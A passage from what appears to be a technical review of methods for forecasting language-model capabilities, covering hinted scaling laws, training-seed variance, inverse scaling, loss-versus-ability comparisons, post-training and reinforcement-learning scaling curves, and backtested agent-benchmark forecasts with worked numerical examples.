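They proved that multi-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first, then the hardest step limits the model's performance, and the line bends the other way. The result can still look like a jump on an ordinary chart, so this does not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that is useless in small models overtakes the others in large ones.

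Suppose one mechanism has a success rate P of 0.25% in the smallest model, and its −ln P falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in size. Its success rate then rises to 0.8%, 2.1% and 4.6% in the next three models. A second mechanism starts at only 0.00003%, but its −ln P falls by 60% each time, so its success rate rises to 0.25%, 9% and 38%. In the first two models, only the first mechanism matters. A forecaster who fits a curve to those two models would predict 4.6% for the largest model, but the true rate is at least 38%. Hu and colleagues found that a two-mechanism curve fitted their data better than a straight line, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models, and a curve with more constants usually fits better.

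### Fine-tuning and hints

Another way to get a signal from small models is to make the task easier for them, measure how much the help improves their scores, and calculate how a larger model would do without the help.

Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) forecast such abilities by fine-tuning models on examples of the task. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Snell's team varied the amount of task data and fitted a law that depends on that amount. Fine-tuned models start to beat guessing at a smaller scale than untuned ones, so a forecaster can find that scale for different amounts of data and extrapolate to a model fine-tuned on none. Snell and colleagues checked the method on four benchmarks on which larger models had already succeeded. In some cases, they could tell whether a model trained with up to four times more compute would beat guessing. The method mainly predicts when scores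 will rise above guessing, so its error is hard to compare with an error in percentage points. Its drawback for dangerous abilities is that someone has to collect good examples of the task and train models on them.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues give the model part of the answer instead. They tried three kinds of hint:

- the opening part of a worked solution, placed in the prompt
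- the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden
- a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution and influences the choice of each next token

In each case, researchers can increase the amount of help, H, from zero, which is the original test. With half the words of the solution visible, all of Marin's Delphi models trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7% on GSM8K. Without hints, models trained with up to 10²² FLOP scored near zero.

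More help turned out to have much the same effect as more compute. This allows a single formula for both:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\!\big(F,\; B+(A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, F is the floor at which weak models score, A and B are the upper and lower ends of the S-shaped curve, and the βs are fitted constants. The forecaster fits the formula to small models' results at every level of help H, then sets H to zero and C to the value for the planned model.

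In an invented example, F and B are 0 and A is 1. With H at 0.8, a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP scores 10% and one trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scores 30%. With H at 0.5, the second model scores 6%. In this formula, compute and help each add to the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)). Comparing the first two scores gives a gain of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in compute, and comparing the last two gives a gain of 6.35 for each unit of help. Without any help, the 10²⁰ FLOP model would score 0.27%, too low to measure on most tests. Three more tenfold increases in compute bring the forecast for a 10²³ FLOP model without help to 13%.

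Such a calculation can be sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the 6% score had been 7%, the forecast would have been 19%. Van Adrichem and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by measuring many levels of help and several models of each size.

They forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model using the teacher model and only Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. They repeated the forecast with nine different sets of small models, and the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, came from models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute.

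The two simpler kinds of hint need only a worked solution, so the researchers could also test them on finished models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Google's Gemma family, using hard competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. Across all the families, the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. In the most extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest one would score close to 100%. It scored 12%, and the forecast made with hints was off by 3 points.

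This is the best result so far for abilities that small models do not show, but it is a backtest on tests with short, checkable answers. The method needs a correct worked solution to each problem, which is hard to get for work that no person can yet do. Hints in the prompt also help only models that can use them. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% even when the prompt included the entire solution except the final answer. The teacher avoids this problem, but it has to use the same tokenizer as the model being tested. The main comparison leaves out cases where every model in a family scored zero, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would forecast an ability that never appears.

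### When training runs split into two groups

Van Adrichem and colleagues at first had only one Delphi model at most compute budgets, and their teacher-based forecasts were off by 10.2 points on average. The average error fell to 3.3 points after they trained more models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and other chance details of training.

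Many apparent jumps in ability may be due to luck in training. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several sizes on counting and addition, then tested them on longer problems than they had trained on. Near the size where the ability seemed to appear, some runs had learned the task, others had failed, and few fell in between. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with model size. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see a jump or a gradual rise, depending on which runs happened to succeed.

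Zhao and colleagues found the same split in real language models. They took two small Qwen2.5 models, erased part of the final layers and retrained each model 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers scored them by loss. This supports a position between Schaeffer's and Du's, in which a single run can jump even under a smooth score, while the probability of the jump changes gradually.

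If the finding holds for large models, a forecaster can at best give the probability that a model will have an ability. Suppose that 70% of runs at the planned size would score about 90% on some task and the rest about 5%. The average is 64.5%, but hardly any run would get that score, so a 70% chance that the model will have the ability is a more useful forecast. Estimating that chance takes many runs, which developers can afford only for small models. Even with small models, if one run in five succeeds, a developer who trains each model three times has a 51% chance of seeing all three runs fail and missing the ability.

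Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a leading model to see whether its abilities split in this way. The Qwen experiment retrained only part of each model, and the cleanest results come from tiny models trained on a single task.

### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tasks, scores get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. If the scores recover in still larger models, they call it U-shaped scaling. In that case, a falling score is more misleading than a flat one, because extending the trend predicts further decline when scores will in fact rise. The best-known case is in the GPT-4 technical report.

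The task, called hindsight neglect, came from a public contest for tests on which larger models do worse. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20 loses $88 on average, so taking it is a mistake even for a person who happens to win. The prompt begins with solved examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose. A model can get all of these right by using only the outcome, but that shortcut gives the wrong answer to the final question.

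OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, probably because the larger ones were better at picking up the shortcut. GPT-4 then got nearly every question right. A forecaster extrapolating from the earlier models' results would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worst.

Such reversals may be common among tasks of this kind. When Google researchers ran the contest's eleven winning tasks on PaLM, which used five times more training compute than the models in the contest, performance fell and then rose with scale on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. These tasks are unusual because people had searched for ones that large models did badly on.

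A flat average can also hide falling scores. If models improve from 30% to 40% on one half of a benchmark and drop from 20% to 10% on the other half, the average stays at 25%. Berti and colleagues list this among the explanations for scores that seem stuck, because scores on questions of different difficulty can follow opposite curves. Plotting easy and hard questions separately would reveal the drop.

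The early-signal methods do little to help predict reversals. Running more tries measures a falling success rate more precisely but doesn't show where it will turn. The formulas of Hu and of van Adrichem can describe a rise or a fall but not both, so they would extend the decline. To predict the recovery, a forecaster would need to understand why the models fail and what a larger one would do differently. For hindsight neglect, the forecaster would need to see that a good enough model would work out the value of the bet instead of copying the pattern in the examples.

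### Which abilities appeared at which loss

OpenAI has the longest published record comparing abilities with pretraining loss. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, presented it in the same post as the loss series discussed earlier.

| Pretraining loss | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | productive use of written reasoning steps |
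| below 0.8 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | unknown |

Pachocki has admitted that none of this was clear in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, says in a comment quoted by thezvi that no one on Earth had predicted it. That is hard to verify, but OpenAI, which had the best information on its own models, does not claim to have predicted it.

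The table is weaker evidence that loss determines ability than Du's experiment is. Du and colleagues kept the data and the design fixed, while OpenAI changed both over the years and matched abilities to losses in hindsight. Post-training also changed, and it can add a great deal of ability at nearly the same loss, as it did with GPT-4o and o1. thezvi accepts that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 but doubts that the lower loss was necessarily the cause, since everything else was improving too.

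In mathematics, OpenAI did know what to test, and it had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. According to Pachocki, the results changed abruptly after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and solutions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Open problems are an extreme form of all-or-nothing scoring, since one bad step invalidates a proof. If a proof takes 100 steps and the model can't correct its mistakes, a success rate of 95% per step gives a complete proof 0.6% of the time, and 99% gives one 37% of the time. The quality of the individual steps may therefore have improved smoothly, but finding that trend would have required grading thousands of failed proofs line by line.

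Pachocki expects further abilities of the same importance to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. His one candidate for a sudden change is research on deep learning itself, and he thinks AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal. He cannot name other candidates, and he concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

Researchers can't use the early-signal methods until they know which ability to test, because repeated sampling needs problems and a way to check the answers, fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and hints need worked solutions. Developers can still keep their small models and the intermediate versions of their large ones. When a new ability appears, researchers can then look for its first traces in the older models and use them to forecast how much further it will develop.

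## Allowing for what is added after pretraining

A forecast based only on pretraining leaves out what a model gains from post-training and from the compute it uses while answering. For OpenAI's o3, these gains came to about 21 points on a capability index, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Researchers have tried to forecast such gains from the best scores of other models with the same pretraining compute, and from the early part of a reinforcement learning run. Neither method has been tested nearly as far ahead as forecasts of loss have.

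### Equal losses and unequal scores

In the post that contained Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
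| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Suppose a forecaster knew only the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss falls by 0.028 and the score rises by 10 points, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. Extending that line gives o3 a score of just under 128, but o3 scored 149. A line through two points is crude, but no curve based on loss alone could fit both GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss and scores 15.5 points apart.

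Pretraining still mattered. GPT-4.5, which had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, beat GPT-4o by ten points. Its base model would probably have scored much higher after the kind of training that produced o3, so the table understates what a low loss makes possible. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A low loss is good evidence that a competent developer can get at least a certain level of ability out of the model, though a higher loss does little to show that the model is weak.

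One reason is that a loss test doesn't let the model reason before it predicts the text, so the test misses the improvement in a model that does far better after writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his own measure, according to Mint. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more contrived reason. A developer could surely build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. That model would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its loss would be infinite.

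According to *Epoch AI*, an outsider's notes on Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic adapted Epoch's software and fits its index, the AECI, to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the AECI scores in the table aren't directly comparable with scores on Epoch's public index. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 can still be checked against the public index. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128.8, and its table of later models gives o3 146.8. That is a gap of 18 points, compared with 22 on Anthropic's index, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks can explain only a small part of the gap.

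OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so a forecaster can't use one company's losses to predict the scores of the other's models. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set.

### Capability boundaries

If post-training varies so much between developers, a forecaster can ask what the best of them achieved with a given amount of pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested more than 2,000 others. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and many share a base model because anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further.

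For each benchmark, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given pretraining compute. They chose the top 2% rather than the single best model because stray results are common in every model family. The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a+\beta z), \qquad z=\log_{10} C, \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here C is the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, L is its height, and a and β set its position and steepness. Quantile regression makes the curve run near the top of the data, rather than through the middle as an ordinary fit would, by penalizing errors unequally. The penalty is 0.98 times the distance from the curve for a model above it and 0.02 times the distance for a model below it.

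To see why this works, suppose 100 models have the same compute. Raising the curve by a small step increases the penalty by 0.02 of a step for each model below the curve and reduces it by 0.98 of a step for each model above. With 98 models below and 2 above, the increase is 98 × 0.02 = 1.96 and the reduction is 2 × 0.98 = 1.96, so moving the curve slightly in either direction doesn't lower the total penalty. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly smoothed version of this penalty.

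The estimates for a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP are as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | On later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% | moved somewhat at first |
| BBH | assorted hard reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | held |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of the MMLU exam | 56.3% | held |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | kept rising |
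| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | held |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | held |

The last column comes from a backtest. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. On the four benchmarks where the boundary held, the share of later models below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result, but an error of two points can double the share of models above the boundary, from the intended 2% to 4%.

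On mathematics, too many later models scored above the old boundary. Developers were getting better at teaching mathematics after pretraining, so a forecast based on the previous year's models would have been too low for the same compute. The gap between base models and the boundary fits this explanation, since it was small on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, and large on mathematics and instruction following.

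The leaderboard's marking method probably explains much of this pattern. Its software marks BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, without letting it write anything first. Only IFEval and the mathematics problems require written answers, and those are the two benchmarks on which the boundary moved. A model trained to reason at length can't use that skill on the other four. The boundary for GPQA may therefore have stayed the same because of the test format, and a forecaster shouldn't take 42% as the limit for a model that can reason before it answers.

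The backtest also looked only a few months ahead, and it compared earlier and later models only within the range of compute that both periods covered. It therefore tested whether the boundary lasts, but not whether it extends to larger models. Knowing the compute helped somewhat: the share of later models below the curve was off by an average of 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 points for a single boundary that ignored compute.

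A developer can use the boundary as a cautious estimate of what a planned budget should deliver with current methods. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true boundary could be higher if a rare type of model does consistently better, and that a new kind of training could raise the whole boundary. Those cases matter most for a safety forecast. A developer with a new post-training method has no reason to expect its model to stay below a boundary estimated from other people's older methods.

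### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

A developer that knows its own method can try to forecast what more of it will do. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on this question, a GPU being the type of chip that trains most models. They fitted the success rate on held-out problems with

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

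where C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate before it starts, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. Half of the possible gain has arrived when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steep the rise is.

The difference between the ceiling and the speed matters when a developer chooses a recipe. Suppose two invented recipes both start from a success rate of 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its midpoint after 4,000. After 1,000 hours the first recipe is ahead, at 35% against 30%. They draw level at 3,500 hours, with about 43% each. After 16,000 hours the second has reached 60% and the first only 48%. A developer who compared the recipes after 1,000 hours and kept the leader would choose the one with the lower ceiling.

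Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. When they repeated a run, the estimate varied by only about two points. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, which uses only part of its weights on each token, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000. These are good forecasts, but they reach two or three times the compute used for the fit, whereas OpenAI extended GPT-4's loss curve by a factor of about 10,000. The main test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

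More importantly for a forecast before training, the curve needs data from a run that has already started. Its constants also depend on the base model. The larger model in the study had a higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A developer whose base model doesn't exist yet would have to fit curves on several smaller base models, then extrapolate the constants. Tan and colleagues (2025) took a step in this direction in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models needed less compute to learn mathematics, but this advantage shrank as the models grew.

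Both studies used problems that a program can grade. No comparable curve exists for reinforcement learning on work such as research planning or negotiation, where the reward is uncertain. A forecaster could measure such a curve, but it might mostly show how well the model had learned to get high scores from the judge.

### More computing at the time of use

Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make good use of a longer answer, so its effect is hard to separate from that of using more compute to answer each question. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, its charts showed accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of each kind of compute. Ord (2025) compared the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* He estimated that using a hundred times more compute per question raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement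 learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would then take roughly 10,000 times more of it. These estimates come from two charts for one old model on one test, so the ratio may be quite different today.

Repeated attempts are easier to forecast mathematically. A model has a different success rate p on every problem, and the problems that matter in the long run are the ones with very low rates. Suppose that the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^{b−1}, with some constant c. The expected share still unsolved after k independent attempts is then

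$$F(k)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; c\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

for large k, where f is the density and Γ(b) is a fixed number for a given b. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and F(k) is exactly 1/(k + 1). Half of the problems are unsolved after one attempt, 9% after ten and 1% after a hundred. With a smaller b, more of the problems are nearly impossible for the model and the unsolved share falls more slowly.

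*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) gave a model up to 250 attempts at repairing each of a set of faults in real software. The share of faults it repaired at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. If the unrepaired share falls as a power law in the number of attempts, these two results give b of about 0.12 and a forecast of about 66% repaired with 2,500 attempts. That forecast would be too high if the model has no chance of repairing some of the faults. It also depends on having a test that can pick out the successful attempt.

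Extra computing at the time of use can partly substitute for pretraining a larger model. In a paper separate from their work on fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a small model could beat one 14 times larger when it was given the computing saved by its smaller size. This worked on problems the small model already had a reasonable chance of solving, but the larger model did better on the hardest ones.

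A forecaster who uses these curves for a future model has to assume that it will gain as much from extra computing as the models in the fit did. But in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues described earlier, newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a slope measured on last year's models would have been too flat for the newer ones.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

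In OpenAI's post on perplexity, Pachocki describes the methods used alongside pretraining as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that pretraining produced. If that is strictly true, the base model already has the abilities of the finished model, and an evaluator could find them before post-training.

Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models were clearly better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. In one comparison, both models had 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

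The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model more likely to use approaches that the base model already used occasionally. It had also made some other approaches rarer, which would explain the four problems the model could no longer solve. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes and found that much of it was sound. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning systematically, counting an attempt only if another language model judged the reasoning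 correct as well as the answer. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME however many attempts both had. The result depends on how good the judge is, but it weakens the evidence that base models catch up.

Others suspected that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model failed every time. On some of the mathematics, they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. But a run of failures can't show that the base model had no chance, because by the formula for straight failures, 256 of them rule out only success rates above about 1.2%.

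Experiments with invented skills avoid part of this problem, because the researchers decide what the model knows beforehand. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, the model could combine more than two. Neither reinforcement learning on single operations nor ordinary training on the model's own correct answers to the combined problems had this effect. The model had learned how to combine operations, which is a new skill in any useful sense, even though it already knew each operation.

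*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended what a model could do in 128 attempts only if the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability, neither already solved nor out of reach, and pretraining had included at least a little of the relevant material. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard mathematics and programming problems, many of which their base models could already solve.

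Part of the disagreement is about words. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. The model would complete the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate per step to 99.9%, it completes the task 82% of the time. One side can say that training only made existing steps more reliable, and the other that the model can now do a task it couldn't do before. By the two thresholds in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, the task went from practically impossible to reliably solved, regardless of what changed inside the model.

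Kaplan's figures can't settle the question either. The index combines ordinary test scores, which rise in the same way whether a model learns something new or becomes reliable at something it used to get right one time in fifty. To tell the two apart, someone would have to give GPT-4o's base model hundreds of attempts at the problems o1 solves.

For short problems with checkable answers, the results of Yue and colleagues suggest a practical way to forecast a model's score after training. An evaluator can give the base model several hundred attempts at each problem and treat the share of problems it solves at least once as a rough upper limit on the trained model's score with one attempt. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The evaluator should not count lucky guesses, and should expect the trained model to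 solve some problems that the base model never solved if the training is long and well targeted.

The same method fails badly for long tasks. In the 200-step example, an evaluator could watch the base model fail a million times and still have no warning that the trained model would succeed four times out of five. Measuring the success rate per step would give a warning, if the evaluator knows the steps and can estimate how reliably the trained model will complete each one. Most dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack, involve long tasks.

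It's also unclear how much further post-training can go without better base models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that current base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, a company could build one without lowering its pretraining loss any further. A developer can look for early signs by giving each new base model a short reinforcement learning run on the tasks of concern. If the trained model solves tasks that the base model never solved in hundreds of attempts, the base model's results are no longer a safe upper limit on performance at those tasks.

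## Forecasting from models that already exist

A forecaster who can't pay for training runs can forecast from the scores of models that other people have built. Outsiders mostly have to work this way, because leading developers rarely publish a model's size or training compute. These forecasts have been fairly accurate up to a year ahead on tests that already existed when the pace of progress stayed the same, but they missed by a wide margin when it changed.

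### A few factors behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* to forecast results on hard tests from results on easy ones. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. A family is a series of models, such as Meta's Llama 2, that one developer trains by the same recipe at several sizes.

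They then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of scores on which the models differ most, then the mix that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first mix, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among the models. Adding a second, which emphasises mathematics and code, and a third, which mainly reflects programming, raised the total to about 97%, so three numbers describe a model's eight scores almost completely.

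The forecast has two steps:

$$S = \theta_f \log_{10} C + \nu_f, \qquad \ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} = \beta \cdot S + \alpha$$

S is the model's scores on the three factors, C is its training compute, and Y is its success rate on the harder task. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The constants β and α depend only on the task, so models from every family can help estimate them.

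Compute predicted the first factor closely within most families, but the compute needed to reach a given score varied widely between families. According to the fitted lines, a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 0.12 on this factor. A model from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family would need only about 3 × 10²² FLOP to match it, and one from Meta's older OPT family would need about 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming the OPT line still holds at that scale.

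Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four of the tasks Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. The table gives the typical error in points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| Task | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
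| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

This comparison favours the factors, because they are calculated from the stronger models' own scores on the easy benchmarks, which are not available before training. Still, the curves predicted fairly well where scores would start to rise sharply, even though the weaker models used to fit them were often only slightly better than chance on these tasks.

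The method also worked for agents. On AgentBench, a collection of tasks that take many rounds of action, the researchers left out GPT-4 and Claude 2 and predicted their scores from models that scored more than ten points lower. The typical error was 1.5 points. On a similar collection, AgentBoard, the forecast for GPT-4 was off by 6 points. Scores on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems, carried the most weight in both forecasts. In May 2024 the researchers published their formulas for other tasks. That September they checked them against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and they report that the forecasts were accurate.

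Another use is to predict whether a technique will help stronger models. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to scores on GSM8K word problems with direct answers and another to scores with step-by-step reasoning. For a model as capable as a Llama 2 trained with 10²² FLOP, the curves give 2.5% with direct answers and 3% with step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning seems to add little. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they give 18% and 64%.

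A forecaster can use the second step alone only if the model is finished and has scores on the easy benchmarks. A planned model also needs the first step, which requires the family's constants. A developer who changes the recipe starts a new family, and nobody knows its constants until the developer has trained and tested a few of its models.

### Dated forecasts for agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* by predicting the best score of any model at a given date. They compared six methods, each starting from either training compute or release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly. The others first predict a measure of general ability, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either Ruan's first factor or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick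 the better of two models' answers.

The backtest split 38 models into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the earlier groups and then used to predict the best scores in the next group. The table shows the typical error, in points, across six benchmarks.

| Measure of general ability | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct forecast) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
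| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Ruan's first factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably predicted well because it reflects better methods as well as larger training runs. But the ranking is uncertain because few of the models were the best available at the time and some test periods lasted only two months.

For their real forecasts, the researchers used release date and Elo, which are public for nearly every leading model. They also ran 17 models through a simple agent program with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with this program and 62% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for simple agents and for the best public ones. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks, on which a score of 1.0 matches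 a human expert.

| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Date of a high score (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks are for the best agents, and the RE-Bench date is for agents with little tuning.

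The forecast for SWE-bench Verified is the easiest to check. The best score had reached nearly 80% by late November 2025, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*, so the forecast of 87% was probably about seven points too high. The best public scores had been in the low sixties in early 2025, so the researchers predicted a rise of about 25 points, and the actual rise was about 17. They were right about the direction and rough size, but they had expected any error to be on the low side. Apollo Research, which took part in the project, warned that the estimates might be too conservative because they ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. One possible cause of the overshoot is that the curve assumed a maximum of 100%, whereas scores would level off below that if some tasks are faulty.

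Companies' published scores can't show whether the 54% forecast was right, because they come from tuned agent programs. To check it, somebody would have to run the original simple program on the models of January 2026. The RE-Bench range spans nearly eight years, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### Extending a line on the calendar

The simplest method is to draw a line through the record scores so far and extend it. The table does this for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. The scores up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's list of record holders, and each line runs through only the first and last record of its period.

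| Records used | Rise per year | Date forecast | Forecast | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.0 | August 2025 | 133 | 150 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | November 2026 | 169 | 174 |

The first forecast misses by 17 points because OpenAI released the first reasoning models three months after its last data point. The second uses the same method and is almost exactly right ten months ahead. The third is five points too low. Between June and November 2026, the record rose at about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. Some of that jump may be noise, since Epoch's 90% range for the June record is about three points either way.

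Even in hindsight, analysts disagree about when the pace of improvement changed. Epoch AI now estimates that reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024 and other models by 6. In an earlier analysis, it estimated that the pace of the best models rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

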